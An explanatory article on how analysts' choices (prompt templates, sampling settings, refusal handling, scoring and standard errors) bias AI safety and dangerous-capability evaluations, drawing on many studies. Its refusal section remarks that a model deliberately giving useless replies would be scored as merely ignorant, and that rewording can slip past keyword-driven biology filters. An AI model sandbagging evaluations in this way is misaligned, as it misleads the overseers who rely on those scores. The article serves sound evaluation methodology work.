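# Analyst degrees of freedom in AI safety evaluations, interpretability and red teaming

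## What analyst degrees of freedom are and how they bias results

Analyst degrees of freedom are the defensible choices open to whoever designs, runs, analyses and reports a test. Psychologists usually call them "researcher degrees of freedom". They matter in AI safety because companies and regulators use test results to judge how dangerous an AI system is, and readers who see only the headline number rarely learn which choices went into it.

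Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write a reply to an input, called the prompt. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. For example, one benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In each item, a user states an opinion and then asks the model a question. The score is the share of replies that do not simply side with the user.

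Suppose two careful teams take the same 70 items. One team offers the model lettered answers and records the letter it picks. The other lets the model reply in its own words and has a second model grade the reply. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran both versions on five models from early 2026, with these shares of non-sycophantic replies:

| Model | Lettered answers | Own words |
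|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

The first team would report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 resists flattery best, and the second that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 does, though neither would have made a mistake. With lettered answers, the flattering option appears next to the independent one, while in free text the model has to produce a view unaided. The two scoring methods may also differ in strictness, and Gringras says the experiment cannot separate these two causes. Free text is not always easier, since the same five models scored 9.2 points lower when answering in their own words on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge.

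### What the term leaves out

A specification is one complete set of choices, from the prompt's wording to the rule for dropping broken replies, and it yields one result. The estimand is the exact quantity the test is meant to measure, as distinct from the number the test produces.

Sampling error is a separate problem that comes from testing on 70 items when thousands of similar ones exist. It shrinks as the test grows, halving when the number of items quadruples. With 70 items, each of the two 15-point leads in the table is only about two standard errors wide (treating the repeated answers to an item as one), so GPT-5.2 and Opus may have swapped places partly by luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the 33 points that Opus gained between formats, which is more than four standard errors. If the formats really do change Opus's score, a test with a million items would show the same gap more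 precisely.

The term does not imply fraud. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which named the concept, reviewed roughly 30 psychology articles to see how researchers handled suspiciously long reaction times. The researchers' rules included cutting the slowest 2.5%, the slowest 10%, everything above 1,000 milliseconds, and everything above 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these rules can be right, so a researcher can justify any of them, and people are good at convincing themselves that the rule that gave the result they wanted was the correct one. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) worries that talk of misconduct leads honest scientists to hear criticism of their statistics as an accusation, and to conclude that their methods must be fine because they are not cheating.

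Trying out different analyses is also a normal part of research. A researcher who runs a dozen analyses and finds a pattern in one can honestly report it as a lead, as long as they disclose the dozen attempts. The paper misleads readers if it presents that pattern as the only thing anyone looked for.

### The 2011 simulation

Simmons and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much analyst degrees of freedom raise the rate of false positives. They generated data for an experiment with two conditions and 20 observations in each, drawing every observation from the same normal distribution so that there was no effect. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when its p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if no effect exists) is below 0.05, so one planned test gives a false positive 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues then allowed some common liberties in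 the analysis and counted how often, over 15,000 simulated samples, at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

| Liberty taken | False positives at p < 0.05 | At p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| B. Ten more observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| C. Adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
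| D. Running three conditions and dropping one, or none | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| A and B | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Together, these choices make a false discovery more likely than not, even though each looks harmless on its own. A stricter threshold of 1% still leaves a false-positive rate of 21.5%. A researcher who varies only when to stop, starting with 10 observations per condition, testing after every additional one and giving up at 50, finds a nonexistent effect 22% of the time.

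The three psychologists also ran a real experiment, in which students listened to a song and then gave their date of birth. Those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard a control song (p = 0.040). In the published version, the psychologists reported 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the age of each student's father. They had tested 34 students, used three songs and collected about a dozen further measures. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

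The 61% figure applies to a researcher who uses all four degrees of freedom and reports whichever analysis gives a significant result. It estimates how bad the problem can get, not the share of published findings that are false.

### The arithmetic of selection

The simplest version needs no simulation. If an analyst runs $k$ independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that every one of them comes out clean is $0.95^k$. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

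$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 22.6% for 5 analyses, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. It passes one half at 14.

Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, though. If every specification gives the same answer, running a hundred of them leaves the false-positive rate at 5%. With weaker positive correlation, the rate falls between 5% and the value the formula gives. The first row of the table involves three tests. Three independent tests would give a rate of 14.3%, but the measures overlap, and the simulated rate was 9.5%. Combining all four liberties gives roughly 72 possible analyses (three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender, four ways to compare conditions). If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97.5%. The simulated rate was 60.7%, which corresponds to about 18 independent tests.

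Many safety tests report a score and no p-value. Selection works on scores too. Suppose $k$ specifications all aim at a true value $\mu$, their results scatter around it with standard deviation $s$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. With normally distributed results, an analyst who reports the highest will on average report

$$\mu + s\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal draws: 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20. Take a true score of 50%, a scatter of 5 points and 10 uncorrelated specifications. The best of them averages 57.7%. At a correlation of 0.75 the excess halves, to 53.8%. The analyst's sincerity does not enter into the formula anywhere.

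### Bias from a single analysis

Analysts can bias a result even if they run only one analysis and report it. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why. Gelman and Loken write a test as $T(y;\varphi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\varphi$ is the set of choices about coding, exclusions and comparisons. Fixing $\varphi$ before seeing the data avoids the problem, while trying many values of $\varphi$ and reporting the best is fishing. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do neither, and instead run one test, $T(y;\varphi(y))$, whose details they choose after seeing the data. Different data would have led these researchers to a different and equally sensible test.

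Their example is a study of how Democrats and Republicans perform on a mathematics problem when it is worded in terms of health care or the military. The researcher might find the expected pattern only among men and explain that men are more ideological, or find it only among women and explain that women are more sensitive to context. In either case, the paper would report just one test.

Tests that an analyst never runs can still raise the false-positive rate. Suppose two independent subgroups are the same size and neither has an effect. The analyst looks at the averages and tests only the subgroup with the larger difference, at the 5% level. That difference is significant exactly when at least one of the two would have been, so the false-positive rate is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, the same as if the analyst had openly run both tests.

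Something similar can easily happen in a safety test. Say that a model's score comes out oddly low. The team reads through the replies, finds that some broke off in mid-sentence because of a length limit, and reasonably removes them. If the score had come out as expected, nobody would have gone looking. The removal may well be correct, but a rule that the team applies only to disappointing results pushes scores one way. (Gringras wrote the exclusion rules before collecting data, and then dropped 625 empty replies under them.)

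Gelman and Loken add that the problem is worst with small effects, small samples and noisy measurements. When a real difference is large and measured well, most reasonable analyses will find it, so the choice among them matters little.

### Changing the question and changing the way of answering it

Many choices in safety testing change the quantity being measured, unlike the choices described so far, which are different ways of measuring the same quantity.

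The number of tries is the clearest example. If each try at attacking a model has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with fifty tries has a $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. Both figures are correct, but the 2% measures how the model fares against a single attempt and the 64% measures how it fares against a persistent attacker, so their average of 33% measures neither.

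If the estimand is how often a model helps with a certain request, two wordings of the prompt that a competent speaker would take to mean the same thing are equally valid, and the average over both (or over fifty such wordings) is a better estimate than either alone. For this kind of variation, it makes sense to run all the specifications and summarise the results. But averaging over different limits on the number of tries produces a number with no clear meaning, so it is more honest to report a separate result for each limit.

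It is not always clear whether two options measure the same thing. If the claim is about how a model treats people who chat with it, lettered answers measure something different from free text, even though both can be described as tests of sycophancy. Two graders reading the same free-text replies, however, are both trying to label the same behaviour. Whether two options are equivalent depends on the tester's claim, so the tester has to state it before seeing the results. Deciding afterwards that an inconvenient format was "really a different question" is another analyst degree of freedom.

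Two studies of AI and biology reached opposite headline results largely because they estimated different quantities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the set of core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. Scale Labs and its partners had novices do biosecurity tasks on a computer, and those with AI consistently beat the internet-only group and outscored trained experts on several benchmarks. Both results can be true, because success on a computer may not carry over to the laboratory. A post from the evaluation organisation METR (2026) noted that, before the laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was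 still unclear what that meant for a beginner in a laboratory.

The laboratory trial also involved choices of the other kind. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, reports the null result on the most demanding measure and then describes a positive trend for the group with AI. The team had registered its plan in advance, but a team free to pick its main measure after seeing the results could have led with either finding.

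### Pressure in both directions

Psychologists are mostly tempted to find an effect, but in AI safety the direction of the temptation depends on who is testing. A company about to release a model has reason to hope for a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, while a researcher presenting a new attack or warning about a danger has reason to hope for a high one. In the example with a true score of 50% and ten uncorrelated specifications, a developer who reports the lowest result will report 42.3% on average, and an attacker who reports the highest will report 57.7%. Their papers would differ by about 15 points on average, even though the model and its behaviour are the same.

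Such comparisons are common in red teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave and report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attack worked. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) summarises work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that these rates seldom meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems.

A choice that statisticians regard as cautious can favour the developer, as a 2024 dispute shows. For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on research tasks related to biological threats. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than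 students without it. OpenAI described the gains as "at most a mild uplift" and said they were not statistically significant.

That verdict depended on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI had compared the groups on five measures, for five tasks, in two cohorts, and with 50 comparisons the threshold would be 0.001. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed total accuracy alone. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate, and so needed no correction. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking, because an unnecessary adjustment had hidden a real signal, and guessed that this was an accident.

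Marcus has the stronger argument about the main test, the single accuracy comparison that the study was built around, but some of the critique is open to its own objection.

 

Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach a high score on formulation, one of the five tasks (4 of 25, against 1 of 25 without it). If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur on a given task about 17% of the time, and there were five tasks on which one could appear.

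The correction makes real effects easier to miss, which matters more in safety than in psychology. Suppose GPT-4 had truly raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test would detect it about 87% of the time at the 5% threshold, but only about a third of the time at the 0.1% threshold. OpenAI recognised this problem and wrote that in tests of model risk, a false negative may be far worse than a false positive. Marcus proposed using a larger group of experts and running a single test, named in advance, with no correction.

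Walsh (2024), reviewing the episode for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that a perceived conflict of interest would remain as long as companies pay for studies of their own models. Outside funding only partly solves this problem, because independent researchers do not automatically get access to unreleased or modified models such as the one OpenAI's experts used.

### Where the choices arise in AI experiments

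*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices researchers make at each stage of a study: which model to test, how to word the prompt, which randomness settings to use, how to design the experiment, how to handle refusals and garbled replies, how to analyse the data, and what to report. The list covers behavioural experiments, in which researchers treat models much like human participants, but a safety test involves nearly all the same decisions. Gringras listed 29 such decisions before collecting data for a single study.

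Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents differ from older ones because running another version takes seconds, costs pennies, and allows almost everything to be adjusted. A psychologist who wants to try another version of a study has to recruit and pay more people. A conventional machine-learning benchmark is cheap to repeat, but its test items and scoring are fixed. A researcher working with AI agents may legitimately try fifteen prompts before settling on one, and the paper's readers will see only the final prompt.

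To show how analyst choices can affect results, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, under 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. By choosing among them, a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. The researcher could even present a selected result as consistent across three models from different families, which most readers would take for a robustness check.

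A catalogue and a demonstration show that this kind of selection is possible and easy, but not how common it is. Counting cases would be hard because abandoned runs leave no trace in a published paper. Psychologists got a rough idea of the scale of the problem in their own field by surveying researchers about their habits and, later, by repeating old experiments. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to having looked at their results so far before deciding when to stop collecting data. In a large 2015 replication project that Vaccaro describes, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. That gap also has other causes, including small samples and journals' preference for positive findings.

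## Prompt wording and sampling settings in dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with grave harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Some of these tests are exams, such as WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons maker would need to know. Cyber tests more often use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a practice computer system.

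A test might include a multiple-choice question such as "Which of these viruses has a genome in several segments: (A) measles, (B) influenza, (C) polio or (D) rabies?" To turn such questions into a score, the tester has to put each one into a prompt, choose how random the replies can be, collect one or more replies, find the answer in each, decide how to handle refusals, and average over all the questions. There are several defensible ways to do each step. Few published studies vary these choices on biological, chemical or cyber tests, so most of what researchers know about their effects comes from ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

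### Templates, system prompts and worked examples

The template is the fixed text around the question. It can include letter or number labels for the options, and an instruction to reply with only a letter or to reason first. Asking for only a letter tends to lower scores on hard questions, at least for models that do not reason before they reply. Showing the options tends to raise scores, since a model that knows the answers to 33 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 50 right. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous material out of training data, calls WMDP-Bio gameable and adds a harder version with 1,076 questions. In that version, the testers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

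A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's message. The tester can leave it empty, copy the one from the company's product, or use it to tell the model that it is an expert helping with authorised safety research. The last option usually raises the score, mainly because the model refuses less often.

The tester can also put worked examples (other questions with their answers) before the test question. These tend to raise scores by showing the model what form of answer to give. They also make the rest of the wording matter less. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity to wording dropped substantially when one example was added to a prompt that had none. Models trained to follow instructions were also less sensitive than their base models.

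In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much trivial changes to a prompt's format affect a model's score. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats, differing only in things like spacing, capitals and punctuation, and tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task. A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In about three-quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

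Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, repeated the exercise on models from 2024 with an even smaller change. They varied only the character between the worked examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. These are the resulting scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark:

| Model | Worst character | Best character | Mean | Standard deviation |
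|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 60.2% | 43.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 65.0% | 49.7% | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 52.0% | 39.8% | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 80.2% | 73.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 8.8 |

A tester could put any of the compared models in first place by choosing the character. But the gap between the best and worst results overstates the usual effect. GPT-4o's worst result, with a question mark, is four standard deviations below its mean, while its best is only one above. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four open models' scores moved by only 1.8 to 10.5 points. Telling Qwen which character to expect raised its average MMLU score by 14.2 points.

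### How much of the effect comes from reading the answer

The way testers extract answers from a model's replies may explain much of what looks like sensitivity to the prompt. A program that searches the reply for an option letter will mark "influenza" wrong even when that is the correct option. One that takes the first standalone capital letter will record "A common mistake is measles, but the answer is B" as answer A. Some testers skip the written reply and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Rigid rules like these tend to lower scores, especially under templates that lead the model to phrase its answer in an unexpected way.

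*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 templates, scoring the results both by rigid rules and with a second model as the judge. For Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 28 points when scoring compared option probabilities and half a point when the judge read the replies. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between templates in the ranking of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark where a program checked whether two expressions were equivalent, the template mattered little under either method, so a good program can do the same job as a judge.

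Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their case is strong for average scores on fairly easy tests, but weaker for hard science questions, which are closer to a dangerous-capability exam. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, the rank correlation among the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Small models may score close together on a test this hard, which makes their order fragile. When human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. Such changes mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of questions, but they matter more when the test is short or a safety decision depends on a few key tasks.

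Newer models still have this problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that surface changes to MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by nearly 20 points in law. The study attributes the drop to the models having memorised the questions. If that is right, averaging over the old and new wordings would be a mistake, because scores on the published wording overstate what the models know. Memorisation could also affect results on other public exams, such as WMDP-Bio.

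The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 current models on 136 families of simple questions. Each family has an original and three close variants, with names changed, clauses reordered or pictures altered. For the 12 best models, originals and variants were about equally hard on average. But in one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 failures in 108 tries on that variant, compared with 11 failures on the other three versions combined. The study kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and some edits changed the correct answer, so the results do not measure the effect of wording on a typical test. They suggest that small edits still change verdicts on single questions much more than they change averages.

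A group of government AI institutes ran the most direct experiment on cyber tests, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They gave two unnamed open models ten attempts at each of 79 tasks from InterCode, a capture-the-flag benchmark. One model solved 67.5% with the standard prompt, 62.0% with added instructions to reason, and 62.8% with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. The other solved 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8% with the same prompts. The institutes found no significant effect of the prompt when they fitted a statistical model to all their experiments. A moderate effect is still possible, because a true change of five points is hard to distinguish from chance with 79 tasks. The testers also had another degree of freedom, because they tried several prompts on the first model before choosing the two alternatives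 to the standard one for the full comparison.

### Temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the temperature $T$ determines how these numbers become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and favours one by 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, and at 2 they fall to about 1.7 to 1. At zero, the model always picks the likelier token. At any other temperature, the system draws a token using a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing, using the top-p and top-k settings.

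Low temperatures usually give better scores on a single try. Higher temperatures make repeated tries more varied, which can help when only one has to succeed. In the institutes' cyber tests, one model did worse at high temperatures while the other hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that the top-p and top-k settings caused the difference, because they restricted the second model's choices but not the first's. The same temperature therefore did not give both models the same amount of randomness.

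Testers can instead run every model with the settings its developer recommends. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this approach to compare Beam with 12 other open models over three complete runs of tests related to biological weapons. Testers can also search for the settings that work best, as *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) does with temperature, top-p and reply length for a cyber agent. That makes sense if they want to find out what a model can do. But a score measured on the same tasks used for the search will be too high, as the formula for the best of $k$ specifications shows. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) guards against this by using 54 InterCode tasks for development and another 36 for testing.

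Sampling also affects whether a model refuses a request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. At temperature 0, an average of 7.8% of requests changed label across the five seeds, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

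Some results change even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Larsen found that one of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of requests at this setting, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The judge also contributes, since at least 9 of Qwen's 81 changes at temperature 0 occurred on requests where all five replies were identical.

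Larsen's overall figures are not the rate at which models help with dangerous requests. If partial help is counted as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The unstable requests also cluster in certain subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the self-harm requests. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

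In a capability test, a model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. A tester who asks again after each refusal will collect more answers, and usually a higher score, than one who accepts the first reply.

### One try, at least one success, or every try

Once a tester has several replies to a question, there are at least three ways to score them. The plainest is the share that are right. Another is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies is right. If the tester collected $n$ replies and $c$ were correct, the estimate is

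$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick $k$ wrong replies divided by the number of ways to pick any $k$ replies. With 2 correct replies out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%. Plugging the observed 20% into $1-(1-0.2)^5$ gives 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

The opposite measure is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ replies are right:

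$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the same example, the chance that two replies are both right is only 1 in 45.

How much a model's pass@10, the share of questions it gets right at least once in ten tries, exceeds its single-try score depends on whether it fails the same questions every time. Suppose two models both score 50% on one try. If one always gets the same half right, its pass@10 is still 50%. If the other has an even chance on every question on every try, its pass@10 is 99.9%. In the institutes' cyber tests, one model solved 49% of InterCode tasks on some of its ten attempts but not all, and the other did so on 57%. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* also reports that extra tries raise scores on capture-the-flag tasks, with diminishing returns.

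Kelly and colleagues used a strict scoring standard. They collected six replies to each question and estimated the chance of getting 16 out of 16 right, with four attempts at each of the four versions in a family. The questions are ordinary ones that most people can answer, and many are about pictures.

| Model | One try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
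| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The top five models each score between 96% and 98% on a single try, but they average 86% when all sixteen tries must succeed. If their errors were random, that average would be closer to 60%, so part of the failure comes from questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong. The gap between models also depends on the measure. Opus trails Astra by less than 7 points on one try and by 29 points when all sixteen must succeed.

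The right measure of a dangerous capability depends on whether the person using the model can recognise a correct answer. Someone attacking a computer system can usually see whether a piece of code worked and try again if it did not, so pass@k is closer to the real risk, and a single-try score understates it. A beginner following a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell a good instruction from a bad one until weeks of work have failed. Consistency matters much more in that case, and a high pass@k could exaggerate the danger.

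### What to do with refusals

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test on which human experts score 50%. It refuses 30 questions, answers 42 correctly and gets 28 wrong.

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 42/100 | 42% |
| Drop them | 42/70 | 60% |
| Assume that the model knew all the answers | 72/100 | 72% |

When a model answers 42 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 30, the tester can report that it scored 42%, below the experts' 50%, or that it beat them by getting 60% of the questions it answered right. The 42% is a reasonable estimate of how often someone who asks once would get a correct answer, but it underestimates what the model knows unless the model would have failed every question it refused. The 60% is an accurate estimate of what the model knows only if the refused questions are as hard for it as the others. Without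 such an assumption, the tester can conclude only that the model knows between 42% and 72% of the answers. It would match the experts if it knew just 8 of the 30 answers it withheld.

Models do not refuse biology questions at random. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models screened 200 biological sequences, of which 100 were stand-ins for toxins and 100 were harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin items and 18 of the harmless ones, so a detection rate that excludes refusals is based on only 29 toxin items. If the model had caught all 29, its detection rate would be 100% with refusals excluded and 29% with refusals counted as misses. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 items, also more often toxin items than harmless ones.

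A refusal may come from a separate filter, which companies often use to block requests before the model replies. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software around it on 61 routine research tasks adapted from published biology. The refusal rate ranged from 7% to 74%, and in most combinations filters caused more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of the tasks and the model itself declined 4%. Testers should count both kinds of refusal when measuring how safe the public product is, but neither when measuring what the model could do for someone who had stolen it, since that person could run it without the filter. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters respond mostly to words such as "pathogen". If so, rewording a question can change the score by changing whether the filter blocks it.

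Testers also have to define a refusal. On several of its biological tests, Reflection AI used a model to label refusals separately from correctness, so scores can be calculated with or without them. Generally, only an explicit statement of unwillingness counted as a refusal on those tests, and a vague reply or one cut off by a length limit counted as a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model that deliberately gave useless replies would be scored as if it didn't know the answers.

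Even a few refusals can lower a model's score when the measure is strict. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on Kelly and colleagues' harmless questions, but a single refusal was enough to fail a run of 16. Counting refusals as correct would have raised its score from 63.0% to 67.4%. For dangerous questions, developers can avoid much of the problem by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse.

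### Averages and their standard errors

To average a model's results, the tester has to decide which tasks to count. InterCode began with 100 capture-the-flag tasks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* drops ten as unsolvable, and Seah and colleagues used a set of 79. A model that solved the same 55 tasks in each version would score 55%, 61% or 70%. Removing broken tasks is sensible, and it raises the score if nobody could have solved them.

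The standard error describes how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of questions from the same source. For a share $s$ of $n$ independent questions, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and a range of about two standard errors on either side gives the usual 95% interval. In the refusal example, the intervals run from 32% to 52% if refusals count as wrong and from 49% to 71% if they are dropped. Both include the experts' 50%, so neither headline is secure with only 100 questions. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the intervals would shrink to 39–45% and 56–64%. The two testers would then contradict each other, and each would be able to claim statistical significance.

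*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the score on each question into its average over repeated tries, $x_i$, and a random part that changes from one try to the next. With $K$ replies to each question, this gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \overline{\sigma^2}/K}{n}}$$

where $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance between tries on the same question. Collecting more replies shrinks only the second term. If a model has an even chance on each of 100 questions, ten replies instead of one cut the standard error from 5 points to 1.6. If it always gets half the questions right and half wrong, extra replies make no difference. In the institutes' cyber tests, going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty.

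The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many exams ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows that, on two popular benchmarks, accounting for these groups can more than triple the standard error. Comparisons between models can be more precise, because the models are usually tested on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends analyzing the difference between the models on each question. If two models each have a standard error of 5 points and their results have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls from 7.1 points to 3.9.

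The standard error doesn't account for the choice of template. It is calculated from the scatter between questions, and a template that lowers every question's chance of success by the same amount adds almost nothing to that scatter. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so Llama-3.1-8B's average score of 40% has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. Su and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.7 points across separating characters, nine times as much. With good scoring, the variation across templates can be smaller than the standard error. When a model judged the answers, Gemma-2's score on ARC-Challenge varied by half a point across templates, compared with a standard error of about 0.9 points.

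A tester can include the template in the uncertainty by treating it as something sampled, like the questions. If scores vary across equally valid templates with a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and the tester averages over $m$ of them chosen at random, the total uncertainty is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{m} + SE^2}$$

If a test has a standard error of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of 4 points across templates, its total uncertainty with one template is 4.3 points. Asking each question ten times under that template cannot reduce the uncertainty below 4 points. Asking each question once under each of ten templates requires the same number of replies and reduces it to about 2.

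## Elicitation effort, risk thresholds and what safety reports disclose

Testers have to compare a score on a dangerous-capability test with a cut-off to reach a verdict such as "below the threshold". Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. It asks the model 100 laboratory questions on which virologists average 50%, and decides that any lower score is reassuring. The model scores 35%, so the company reports that it is below the threshold.

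That verdict depends on several choices besides the prompt and the sampling settings. The testers picked a version of the model, which may or may not have been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They picked a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, and they limited the number of tokens and attempts. They also chose virologists as the comparison group and the virologists' average as the cut-off. The version, the scaffold and the limits all affect elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can.

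### Why a low score may not show low capability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the assumptions behind verdicts of this kind. Applied to the virus test, their analysis gives an argument with four premises:

1. The company has thought of every way in which the model could help a beginner grow the virus.
2. A model that does badly on the laboratory questions could not give that help.
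3. The testers got answers at least as good as any that a beginner could get.
4. The model scored below the cut-off.

If all four are true, the model could not give a beginner that help. The test establishes only that the model scored below the cut-off, so the company has to defend the rest in some other way.

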